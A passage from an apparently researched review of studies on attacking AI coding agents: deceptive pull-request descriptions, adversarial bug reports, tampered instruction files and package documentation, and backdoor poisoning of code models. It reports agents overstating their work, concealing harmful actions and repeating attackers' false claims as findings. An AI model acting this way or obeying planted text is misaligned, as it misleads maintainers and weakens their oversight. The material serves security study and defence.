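Some descriptions worked much better on some models than on others. When the description stressed that a delay would harm customers, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the changes, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned at greater length about the claimed urgency and rejected 80%. Descriptions full of unfamiliar technical language lowered the rejection rates of Grok Code Fast and Kimi K2.5 to between 30% and 40%, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still rejected more than 90% of the changes.

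Some descriptions hid the dangerous change in a long list of harmless changes that were not in the diff. Most of the agents could catch this by comparing the list with the changed files, but Grok Code Fast rejected only 15% of these pull requests. It also tended to take claims that another AI agent had written the code as evidence that the change was harmless.

Melo and colleagues argue that resistance depends on both what an agent knows about vulnerabilities and whether it verifies the author's story. GPT-5.5 fits this account, since it used its tools heavily and rejected many changes whose descriptions didn't match the code. But DeepSeek V4-Flash used its tools even more in a typical review and was still among the weaker agents. Opus 4.7 used its tools about as often as Grok Code Fast, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, but did far better than all three. So what an agent looks for and how it interprets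 the evidence must matter more than how often it uses its tools.

Opus 4.7 was also the most likely to flag pull requests as deceptive. About a quarter of its reviews described the pull request as social engineering, a fabricated justification or an attempt to reintroduce a vulnerability. Less than 1% of GPT-5.5's reviews did so, though it too rejected most of the changes. An explicit warning could help a maintainer, who might then check the contributor's other work.

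The agents didn't always explain the danger correctly when they rejected a pull request. Melo and colleagues had another model judge whether each rejection was based on the actual security fault. For SQL injection, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed this test more than 80% of the time. For use-after-free faults, where a program uses memory it has already released, they passed only 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. The agents often described the memory error well enough for a maintainer to know which line to repair, but didn't explain how an attacker could exploit it, so these low figures partly reflect strict scoring.

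Every pull request in the benchmark was malicious, so the results can't show whether the strongest agents recognised false explanations or gave little weight to any explanation. Thornton's test has the same limitation. Pairing each malicious change with an honest one that has the same description, but where the gateway or approval it cites is real, would show how often the agents reject legitimate changes.

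### Reasons copied from the author

Agents that approved a malicious change often presented the attacker's reason for it as their own finding. Many of the descriptions claimed that a deleted check was redundant because another part of the program did the same job. The agents often noticed the deletion, repeated this claim and concluded that the change was safe, without looking for the other protection. Kimi K2.5 was especially prone to this, and approved one change because it "removes redundant defensive code". GPT-5.4-nano sometimes repeated the description word for word.

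An approval doesn't have to include a claim about the code, but these reviews included a false one. Because the agent copied the claim from the pull request description, a maintainer who reads both appears to have two independent sources for it. The review would be less misleading if it reported that the author considers the check redundant and that the agent hasn't confirmed this.

GLM-5's results are the clearest evidence that the description, rather than the difficulty of the code, caused some of the approvals. GLM-5 did worst when the description cited an invented earlier approval, but it rejected over 80% of the changes it approved this way when the same code came with other descriptions. In one case, it accepted a diff as a correct cleanup when the description cited the invented approval, but with a different description it rejected the same diff for "removing critical security features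 under false pretenses".

Each agent saw each pull request only once, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance. But if the code had been unusually hard to judge, GLM-5 should have missed the fault under most of the other descriptions too. One of the 15 styles was nearly neutral, with only a sentence or two of routine maintenance language, so a comparison with that style would show how much effect the invented approval had.

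GPT-5.5 also accepted some false explanations, usually when they made the change look like coherent engineering work. It approved one pull request on the grounds that the change correctly restored automatic login after a user confirmed an email address, and added that the updated tests matched the new behaviour. Tests that come with a change can show that the code does what the author intended, but not that the intended behaviour is secure.

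### Evidence in other files

Review agents have trouble with evidence outside the changed files even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeRabbit on 31 malicious pull requests without varying the descriptions. It blocked 24 but identified the real vulnerability in only 16. In seven of the 31, the reviewer had to look in files the pull request didn't touch, and CodeRabbit identified none of those vulnerabilities. All 16 it identified were among the other 24, where the changed files contained all the evidence.

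In one real codebase, a change let users supply the ID of a saved run. Existing code elsewhere looked up the run without checking that it belonged to the current project, so a user could reach another project's data. A reviewer blocked the change, but for an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. A contributor could have fixed that problem and left the vulnerability in place.

CodeRabbit also often failed to identify missing protections. It blocked nine of 14 pull requests that lacked a necessary protection but identified what was missing in only three. To recognise this kind of fault, a reviewer has to know that the check should exist, perhaps because similar functions have one. The reviewer needs to make the same sort of comparison to test a description's claim that a deleted check was redundant. An agent that rarely makes this comparison unprompted may be unlikely to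 notice that the claim is false.

Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the number of files may not be the only thing that made them hard. The researchers were also testing their own reviewer, which had originally found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. The set may therefore have favoured vulnerabilities that their tool was good at finding.

### Claude Code and CodeRabbit on real projects

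Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two agents in configurations that open-source projects use. They chose 33 past CVEs from 20 projects, covering nine programming languages and 24 classes of weakness. Claude Code reviewed 17 changes that reintroduced a vulnerability, using each project's own review prompt, and CodeRabbit reviewed the other 16. The researchers worked on isolated copies of the projects and let Claude Code read files, inspect the project's history and search the web, but not run code.

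In the baseline test, the commit message and description listed only the changed files. Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The vulnerability Claude Code let through affected only a configuration the project advised against. CodeRabbit's three approvals came from a serious bug in its review system, which the researchers reported to the company. When they simulated a fix for the bug, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in each of five further reviews.

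Next they added three fixed claims that an attacker could reuse for any project. One invoked an expert's authority, one asserted that the change was correct, and one misdescribed what the change did. They tried all eight combinations of these claims, including none, on each of the 33 vulnerabilities, making 264 attempts. Only one attempt turned a rejection into an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews.

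The fixed claims may even have made approval less likely. The researchers reviewed each rejected baseline pull request ten more times. Claude Code approved 7 of 160 repeats, and CodeRabbit approved 11 of 130. Of the 264 attempts with fixed claims, 128 involved changes that Claude Code had rejected at baseline and 104 involved changes that CodeRabbit had rejected. If the claims had made no difference, the expected number of approvals would have been

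128 × 7/160 + 104 × 11/130 = 5.6 + 8.8 ≈ 14.

The actual number was one. This is a rough comparison, because all 18 approvals in the repeats came from just four pull requests.

The claims backfired in the reviews. Claude Code had approved only one change at baseline. It rejected that change when a new description claimed that the code added a protection, because the code removed that protection. Another review included the comment that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". Claude Code also wrote that attackers disguise malicious code as routine cleanup, and it caught one change by consulting the project's security policy.

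Differences in the tests may explain why this seems to conflict with *SEVRA-BENCH*, where invented approvals and expert assessments misled the weaker agents. The Claude Code setups used more capable models than most of those agents, and the published review prompt from strapi explicitly covered security. Claude Code could also see the project's history, including the original fix, which Melo and colleagues had hidden. Their descriptions were also tailored to each change, unlike the fixed claims.

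An adaptive attacker, who can see the agent's reviews and try again, succeeded in 32 of the 33 cases, so an agent's resistance to fixed claims is a poor guide to how it will handle such an attacker. Removing the attacker's text brought the results back to the baseline.

### Results for newer reviewers

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests on 159 changes that brought back known vulnerabilities in 132 projects. The reviewers were Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and an exploit still worked on the approved code.

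An attack counted as successful if any of five description styles from *SEVRA-BENCH* worked, yet only 7 of the 159 changes got past Sonnet 5 and 2 past GPT-5.5. When the attacker revised the description after each rejection, 13 changes got past Sonnet 5 and 2 past GPT-5.5. With 2 successes in 159, the true success rate against GPT-5.5 could plausibly be as high as 4.5%.

These rates are much lower than in the earlier experiments, but newer models are only one possible explanation. The reviewers also had instructions to check security and confirm that the author had dealt with earlier concerns, and they could run the code to test it. GPT-5.5 appears in both studies, so at least part of its better result must come from differences in the prompt, the tools or the pull requests. An experiment that changed only the prompt, or only the ability to run code, would help project owners decide which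 of these protections is worth adopting.

Gong and colleagues also tested false code comments that the attacker revised after each rejection. These succeeded in only 2 of 159 cases against either reviewer. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had reported success rates above 90% for this kind of attack on older or smaller models, so current review agents seem to resist it much better.

Text still helps an attacker who can also change the code. When the attacker could revise the code, the description and the replies to the reviewer, 70 of the 159 attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 33 when only the code could change. Low success rates for attacks that change only the description therefore shouldn't reassure projects that let contributors respond to reviews, as nearly all do.

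Gong and colleagues also gave Sonnet 5 the developers' genuine repairs for the 33 vulnerabilities where the attack that changed only the code had succeeded. It approved all of them, so it wasn't resisting attacks simply by rejecting everything. But the repairs added protections, which made them easy to accept. Gong and colleagues didn't test the reviewers on honest changes that removed a protection for a good reason outside the repository.

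The experiments by Melo and colleagues, Alexopoulos and colleagues, and Gong and colleagues all reintroduced published vulnerabilities, which the models may have seen in training. Melo and colleagues suggest that agents might therefore do worse on unpublished ones. Their benchmark also leaves out attacks spread over several pull requests, each of which may look harmless by itself. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built a test for such attacks from ten real projects and used it to evaluate Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's reviewer and the open-source OpenCodeReview.

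### Responses from projects and vendors

Alexopoulos and colleagues sent their findings to CodeRabbit and the maintainers of the projects they had studied. CodeRabbit acknowledged the report and was still discussing it internally when the researchers wrote the latest version of their paper. Three maintainers responded with interest. The security team at strapi sent feedback, and a developer of the database tool whodb met the researchers to discuss remedies.

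As an immediate measure, the researchers suggest that projects could stop running automated security reviews on pull requests from untrusted contributors, because an approval may create false confidence. But projects would then also lose correct rejections, which were common in the baseline tests. A project could instead keep the warnings and ignore the approvals, which would preserve most of the benefit as long as a person still reviewed the code.

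OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, advises developers in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to treat bug reports, pull requests and comments as untrusted input to coding agents. It also recommends tools that remove or flag suspicious patterns before an agent reads the text. These tools may catch planted instructions, but a false statement that the security team approved a change looks the same as a true one.

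## Bug reports and repository files that mislead assistants

An attacker who files a convincing bug report can get a project's own assistant to propose a harmful change and explain why the project needs it. Unlike a pull request, the report may contain no code for a reviewer to inspect, and a repair agent writes the code afterward. Attackers can use instruction files, documentation and package descriptions in similar ways.

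### From a report to a diagnosis and a patch

A repair agent reads the bug report and usually tries to reproduce the fault, for instance by running the program on the input the report describes. It then looks for the code responsible, changes it and runs the project's tests. If the tests pass, the surrounding software can automatically open a pull request that describes the fault and the repair.

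An agent's patch depends on its diagnosis of what the program does wrong and why. Agents often misdiagnose bugs even without an attacker. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined 188 failed repairs and found that 127 (67.6%) contained at least one false claim that, if corrected, would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect in its patch. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed that a permission check covered every change to a music playlist. The check covered only changes to the tracks, so the patch still let other users overwrite a public playlist's metadata.

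A false bug report can give an AI coding assistant the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a report says that customers see "access denied" on the payments page and blames a faulty permission check. The assistant opens the page as a user without permission and sees the message. This reproduces the symptom, but running the program can't show whether the message is a fault, because that depends on who is supposed to have access. If the assistant accepts the report, it will claim a fault that doesn't exist and describe deleting the check as a repair. The tests may still pass if none of them tries the page as an unauthorised user.

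Planted instructions and planted evidence are also hard to tell apart in bug reports. A repair agent's job is to carry out the requests in those reports, so it can't ignore every request in untrusted text.

### Fifty-one adversarial bug reports

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested such attacks on SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. SWE-agent ranked first on a standard test of repair systems when they began in May 2025. They had a small open model write 51 false bug reports in the style of a hurried developer, and used isolated copies of five well-known Python projects (Django, Flask, pip, Requests and scikit-learn).

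SWE-agent produced a patch for each of the 51 reports, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. The table also shows how many attacks the best filter flagged before repair, and how many patches failed the project's tests or received a security comment from GitHub Copilot's reviewer.

| Aim of the report | Reports | Attack succeeded | Flagged by best filter | Failed the tests | Security comment from Copilot |
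|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security repair | 14 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Add test code that attacks the build system | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Waste effort on a pointless change | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Add unrelated material | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 12 | 30 |

The last two kinds of attack waste time but don't make the project less secure. Excluding them, 33 of 38 attacks succeeded, or 87%.

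A security researcher and a penetration tester judged each patch by whether it achieved the attack's aim, and settled disagreements by discussion. Przymus and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not reflect whether anyone could exploit the result in practice.

The experts judged patches, and the study did not score the agent's diagnoses separately, so the 90% figure is not the rate at which SWE-agent made false claims about code. An agent can delete a check because it believes the check is faulty, or merely because it is following the report's instructions. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since SWE-agent still wrote a plausible patch when the report was a request to revert recent changes with almost no reason given. The researchers published the agent's full logs, so someone could still count how often it falsely said the code was faulty.

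In the paper's main example, the reviewer, Copilot, made a misleading statement about a patch. After a bug report that a security check in Django rejected legitimate web pages, SWE-agent removed the check. Copilot's review described the patch as removing a "now-unused" search pattern and its associated error handling. The pattern was unused only because the patch had deleted the code that used it, but a maintainer who read the summary might think that the patch tidied up dead code. There was no comparison review without the bug report, so it is unclear whether the report caused this description.

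### What the filters and later checks caught

The best filter applied before repair was a short prompt that asked OpenAI's o4-mini whether anything about a report looked suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 reports, or 47%. The same prompt with GPT-4.1-mini flagged 12. Filters built for AI security did much worse. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, which detects prompt injection, flagged three reports between them. IBM's Granite Guardian, which detects harmful intent, flagged five, and Meta's Llama Guard flagged none. These filters have little to detect in a report that complains about an over-strict check, because it reads like an ordinary complaint.

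Przymus and colleagues also ran their own filters on 100 real reports from the Requests project. The o4-mini filter wrongly flagged three, and the GPT-4.1-mini filter wrongly flagged 34. Even the lower rate could be a burden where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 reports were malicious, a filter with these rates would flag 47 of them and 297 genuine ones, so about six in seven flagged reports would be genuine.

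After repair, Copilot's comments included a security hint for 30 of the 51 patches, which is the basis for the study's finding that checks after repair were effective in 58% of cases. But a hint does not stop a patch, and many of the hints were hard to find. Only one patch had a security comment that Copilot displayed with high confidence, while 17 had low-confidence comments that a reviewer must click to see. According to the paper's text, 27 patches had security comments attached to particular files, but its table lists only 15, which fits the total of 30 better. If the table is right, at least 14 of the 30 patches had no security hint that a reviewer would see without clicking.

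The static analyser CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches, and 35 of them caused no new test failures. Tests worked best against patches that undid a security repair. Half of those failed, probably because some of the original repairs had come with tests. Together, the best filter and Copilot's comments would have caught 35 of the 51 attacks (69%) if a person had read and acted on every comment.

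An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance. They thought a closer look would expose most of them, especially those asking for code that sent secrets to an outside server. Reports asking for changes that undid a security fix were harder to recognise. Checking a report also costs more than writing one. The average report cost about $0.0003 to write, while the best filter cost $0.0027 to check it and SWE-agent cost $0.87 to attempt a repair.

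### Reports that contain a real bug

An attacker can also hide a harmful request in a report of a real bug. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) describes attacks where the agent correctly fixes the bug and passes every test but also adds a vulnerability. The pull request can then be truthfully described as fixing the bug.

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test built from 150 real bugs. Each bug report had five adversarial versions, each for a different kind of weakness, such as letting an outsider run commands or using a weak method to scramble sensitive data. Agents running on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R produced patches that passed the tests but contained the weakness in 48.5% to 54.0% of cases. With reports based on the earlier attack, the same models did so in 18.8%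 to 26.4% of cases.

These rates probably overstate how often a new report would work, because Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already made an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro insert the weakness. The attacks also did little to stop agents from fixing the original bugs. GPT-5-Mini fixed more of them with the adversarial reports (63.5%) than with the original reports (55.3%), perhaps because the adversarial ones gave more detailed instructions.

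They also tried Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had worked on all three models, and 85.4% of those attacks succeeded. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions better. But this figure isn't comparable with the others, since it comes only from the most effective reports. What it does establish is a minimum. Even if Opus had resisted all of the other 544 reports, the attacks would have succeeded in

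0.854 × 206 / 750 ≈ 23%

of the full set.

The most direct record of false statements comes from Trad and colleagues, who tested four language models as judges. Each judge saw the bug report, the patch and the findings of static analysers. The researchers sampled 600 cases in which a judge had called an attack harmless, and used another model to sort the judges' reasons. In 359 cases, the judge described the harmful request as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161, it cleared the request because nothing stated a malicious purpose. The sample took equal numbers from each combination of judge, repair model and attack, so these counts show which mistakes were common among the failures, but not how often judges make them.

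Surprisingly, the attacker's report raised the judges' average accuracy, from 55.4% when they saw only the patch and the analysers' findings to 65.9% when they also saw the report. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 55.2% to 75.8%. A judge that sees both the report and the patch can check whether the reported bug requires every change in the patch. A false report may therefore mislead the agent that acts on it but help a reviewer detect the attack.

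### Project instruction files

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It covers how to build and test the software, where its parts are and which conventions to follow. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that agents used these files more than any other kind of documentation. After consulting documentation, agents ran tests as their next step at about a quarter of the expected rate. This is a correlation, and the reason may be that agents read documentation early in a task, before there is anything to test.

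An attacker who could edit an instruction file might add a false claim that the project's framework cleans all user input before it reaches a database query. An assistant that relied on this claim could say that the customer lookup is safe, even though it builds its query by joining strings. One false sentence in an instruction file could affect every later session, whereas a false comment mostly affects work on the code around it.

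The evidence that agents trust these files over code comes from tests without an attacker. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites experiments in which agents followed instructions that researchers had made conflict with the existing code. The conflicts concerned coding conventions, such as style, and an agent has good reason to follow a style rule over old code because the project may be changing its style. But code can disprove a factual claim about security, so these results don't show how often agents would repeat a false one.

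Skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks, carry a similar risk. Users often install them from public collections. According to *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026), agents treat a skill's documentation as authoritative and tend to copy its examples, including any malicious code in them. A person who checks a skill before installing it may not see everything the agent will read, because the formatted page can hide text that remains in the file (*When Skills Lie*, 2026).

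### False claims about packages and interfaces

Software projects depend on packages that other people publish, and an assistant often chooses which ones to install. If an attacker's text leads the assistant to recommend a malicious imitation as the real package, the user may install the attacker's code even if the project itself has no vulnerabilities.

Tampered repository files can lead a coding agent to use an unsafe package. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies altered instruction files that make an agent import the attacker's package whenever a task would normally need a particular genuine one. The attacker doesn't need to know which agent or model the victim uses. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), the attacker changes only a project's setup documentation, so that an agent installs a package from the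 wrong source, under the wrong name or in a vulnerable version. A developer following the same instructions might pause at an unfamiliar name, but an agent may install the package straight away.

When a user asks a question, some assistants also search a large collection of documentation and add the best matches to the model's prompt. *ImportSnare* (2025) tested poisoned documentation for matplotlib, a popular Python package for drawing charts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the assistant's model. The documentation promoted an imitation called `matplotlib_safe`. The attack began to succeed more often once poisoned documents made up more than 3% of those that mentioned matplotlib, or about 0.01% of the whole collection. The attacker had to compete only with documents about matplotlib, which were about one in 300. A large collection therefore gives little protection if the attacker can write about the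 topic users will ask about.

An assistant makes a false statement if it calls an imitation package the official library. Recommending the package is not in itself a false statement, though a user will probably assume from it that the package is genuine. Researchers who count malicious imports or suggestions measure the harm directly, but they may miss differences in what the assistant told the user.

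Documentation can also falsely describe an interface as safe, for example by stating that a database function cleans its input when it doesn't. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It uses 40 secure-coding rules drawn from OWASP guidance and the CWE catalogue, including one that recommends parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection. The researchers corrupted rules by adding contradictions, instructions or misleading qualifications, or by swapping names and numbers, and tested a system for detecting the changes. Testing detection doesn't measure how often a corrupted rule would mislead an assistant. A suitable test would show an assistant the same function with true and with false documentation, and count how often it called the function safe in each case.

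### False accounts of the agent's own work

Agents also make false statements about what they have done, often without an attacker. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave developers in real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another said the new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" while the old version was still running.

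Agents often give false accounts even when no one has attacked them, so a false account from a compromised agent is weak evidence that the attack caused it, unless the agent is also run without the attacker's text for comparison.

An attacker has reason to want a false account from the assistant, because a user who knows about a harmful action may be able to undo it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to compromise agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded.

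That figure combines two questions: how often the agent took the action, and how often it then hid it. The share of compromised agents that hid the action is

P(hidden | harmful action) = P(harmful action and hidden) / P(harmful action).

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 8.5% of attempts succeeded overall, so it left the user unaware in about 53% of the cases where it took the action. Dziemian and colleagues report the same 53% as the rate at which the model passed both tests. Read the same way, their other figures are 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures cover coding agents, agents that used other tools and agents that operated a computer.

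The participants were trying to make the agents conceal the action, so these rates don't show how often agents would conceal it without encouragement. Participants could also see the conversation before they wrote an attack, which real attackers usually can't. Some of the successes were probably omissions, not false claims, because every concealment test required the final reply to leave out the injection and the harmful action, but only some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done.

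Researchers have also reported that attackers can make the dialogue in which an agent asks permission to act misdescribe the action.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how often agents warned their users about an attack. They put data-stealing scripts in copies of 20 real projects, then gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, an ordinary task in each. The scripts sent out a planted secret in 45.5% of runs when the task was running the tests, 24.9% when it was setting up the project, 14.8% when it was adding a feature and 8.6% when it was fixing a bug. Codex warned users less often when running tests than when setting up a project. An agent could truthfully report that all the tests passed but not mention that one of them had stolen a secret.

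Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made warnings more common but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. According to Zhu and colleagues, this was often because the agent gave the warning only after the script had run.

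## Bug datasets as raw material for attacks and as training data

When an open-source project fixes a vulnerability, it usually leaves a public record of the faulty code and the fix. Bug datasets collect thousands of these records. Researchers use them to test coding assistants and to train models that detect faults. An attacker can use the same records to find flaws worth reintroducing, or can add false samples to training data so that a model learns to label faulty code as safe.

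### What a bug dataset contains

A record for the customer lookup would contain the file with the string-joining query, the file with the parameterised query, the CVE number and a label such as CWE-89. *CrossVul* (Nikitopoulos, Dritsa and colleagues, 2021) collected file pairs of this kind in more than 40 programming languages. Alexopoulos and colleagues, who took their test files from CrossVul, reported that it contained 13,738 pairs. They kept only the pairs whose repair changed a single file and whose files were short enough for the models to read, then sampled 250 of the remaining 3,968. Three of the sampled "vulnerable" files contained only a "404: Not Found" message.

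PrimeVul contains functions instead of whole files. It has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, according to *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026). A model that called every function safe would be right 97% of the time, so researchers often use a subset of 5,480 pairs that matches each vulnerable function with its repaired version. PrimeVul's creators also removed copies that differed only in formatting, so that the same vulnerable function would not appear in both the training and test sets (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024).

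Secommits, the source for SEVRA-BENCH, lists commits that fixed known vulnerabilities. *A ground-truth dataset of real security patches* (2021) describes an earlier collection of 8,057 security-related commits from 1,339 projects. The collection includes commit messages, CVE summaries and, for comparison, 110,161 commits unrelated to security.

### Bringing back old vulnerabilities

Reversing a repair, by putting back the lines it removed and deleting the lines it added, restores the original flaw. Several of the pull request experiments described earlier got their vulnerable code this way. Researchers like this method because the flaw is real, its type is known, and it comes with the surrounding code of a full project, which Thornton's hand-written samples lacked. Melo and colleagues also wanted to avoid the telltale oddities of vulnerable code written by a language model.

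SEVRA-BENCH was built by selecting records from Secommits, restoring each project to its state just after the repair, and reversing the repair. It includes the 150 records where this worked cleanly and the flaw could still be traced to its public record.

The benchmark's 2,250 pull requests therefore contain only 150 different code changes, each with 15 descriptions, so it covers persuasion more thoroughly than vulnerabilities. An agent that can't recognise one flaw may fail on it up to 15 times. The main test also left out pull requests that both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano had rejected. Both were among the eight models tested, so the omission probably lowered their scores relative to the other six.

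Alexopoulos and colleagues worked with more recent versions of their projects, where later edits sometimes made it impossible to simply revert a fix. In those cases, they had Claude Opus 4.5 undo the fix's logic, and two of the researchers checked that the flaw was back.

Attackers benefit from old vulnerabilities for similar reasons. They don't have to discover a flaw, they may be able to reuse an existing exploit, and they can automate the work across many projects. Someone with a single target doesn't need a dataset, because the project's own history and security notices identify the fixes, so withholding the datasets would do little to protect projects. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their persuasive descriptions could also help attackers, but note that most of the tactics were already known from real incidents.

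An attacker who reverses a repair leaves the original repair in the project's history, where a reviewer can find it. Alexopoulos and colleagues call this a best case for the defender and expect that an agent fooled by a reversal would also be vulnerable to other attacks.

### Teaching a detector to miss faults

Bug datasets also serve as training data. A model that learns to detect faults is trained on many labelled functions, and training makes each function's label more probable. Suppose an attacker adds some queries built by joining strings, all labelled "safe" and all containing the same odd but harmless line. The rest of the training data labels such queries "vulnerable", so the odd line best predicts the "safe" label, and the model learns to treat it as a sign of safety.

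This is called a backdoor, and the odd line is its trigger. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) is an early study of such attacks on models of code. Wrong labels without a trigger can also mislead a model, but correctly labelled samples of similar code counteract them, and ordinary tests may reveal the damage. A backdoor stays hidden until someone submits code containing the trigger, for instance in a pull request.

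Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured how many poisoned samples it takes to backdoor a fault detector in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*. They trained CodeBERT, a small and fairly old model, on 21,854 C and C++ functions from the Devign dataset. They poisoned either 0.5% of the samples (about 109) or 0.1% (about 22), choosing them at random or with a method that favours samples where the trigger has the most influence. The table shows how often the trained model classified functions as sound when they were labelled faulty and contained the trigger.

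| Trigger | No poisoning | 109 random samples | 22 random samples | 22 chosen samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed branch that never runs | 56.7% | 92.9% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| A varied branch that never runs | 55.8% | 90.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| A check that always passes | 50.8% | 98.3% | 57.4% | 61.1% |
| A renamed function | 63.4% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| A number written another way | 58.1% | 84.5% | 53.8% | 61.3% |

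Without any poisoning (first column), the detector already missed more than half of these functions. For the fixed branch, the poisoned samples raised the miss rate from about 57% to 93%, so they caused roughly 36 of every 93 misses, assuming they prevented none. With only 22 random samples, most of the triggers had little or no effect.

The detector's accuracy on ordinary code was only 63.1% before poisoning, and poisoning changed it by no more than 0.6 points on average, so a developer who tested the model in the usual way would not have noticed the attack.

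Many of the Devign labels are also wrong. PrimeVul excludes Devign because many of its commits had nothing to do with security, and an audit discussed below found real vulnerabilities in only 47 of 100 sampled functions. Some of the functions that the poisoned detector was counted as wrongly clearing may therefore not have been vulnerable. The experiment shows that an attacker can control the detector's verdict, but it doesn't show how often that verdict would be false.

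Lee and colleagues' second task gives cleaner evidence. They trained CodeBERT to judge whether two Java functions do the same thing, which is also a claim about code. Without poisoning, the model wrongly classified matching functions as different in about 8% of pairs containing the trigger. With 160 poisoned samples among 80,000 and the fixed branch as the trigger, it did so in 96%. With 80 random samples, the average was 60%, but results varied greatly between training runs, so an attack with so few samples would be unreliable.

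### False summaries

A code summariser states what code does, so a poisoned one makes false statements directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained three small models to describe Java functions. In the poisoned samples, they added a trigger to the function and replaced its description with the claim that the function safely loads training data from disk. In one example, the function actually reverses a string.

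Twenty poisoned samples among 300,000 were enough to produce the false sentence for more than 80% of functions with the trigger. Wang and colleagues also report a successful backdoor with 20 samples among 454,451 (about 0.004%), whereas most earlier studies had poisoned more than 1% of the data. An unpoisoned model would almost never write the same sentence by chance, so nearly every appearance is due to the attack. Lee and colleagues' fault detector had no such near-zero baseline.

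The fixed sentence makes the attack easy to measure, but it would often look wrong to a reader. A maintainer who read that a string-reversing function loads data from disk would suspect a malfunction. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) has the same limitation because it uses almost the same sentence as its target. A real attacker would want a summary that suits the code, such as a claim that the customer lookup uses a parameterised query. These experiments don't show how many samples it would take to make a model produce such summaries.

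Batch size matters as well as the number of samples. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the data, one of the models, CodeT5, gave the false summary more than 30% of the time after training on one sample at a time, but never after training on larger batches. In a larger batch, the clean samples may outweigh the poisoned one.

Evidence from general language models suggests that a larger training set offers little protection against poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stayed roughly the same across these sizes. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of it that an attacker needed to poison was about 43 times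 smaller. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

Older research on poisoned code models mostly concerned the code the models write. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two earlier attacks. The first put undisguised insecure code into training files, where a static analyser could find it, and a later one hid the insecure code in comments. Their own attack, CodeBreaker, disguised the code itself, so that neither static analysers nor GPT-4 flagged the training files or the model's later suggestions. The checkers they used are now dated, and a model that suggests insecure code hasn't necessarily said anything false. But the study showed that scanning training data for known faults won't reliably remove samples written to evade the scan.

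### Poisoned feedback from users

Attackers may not need to publish any code. Many chat assistants let users rate answers, and developers use some of these ratings for further training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could teach a model something false this way. The user can choose the question and the rating but can't write the answer, so the researchers used prompts that made the model give a false answer some of the time, then rated the false answers highly.

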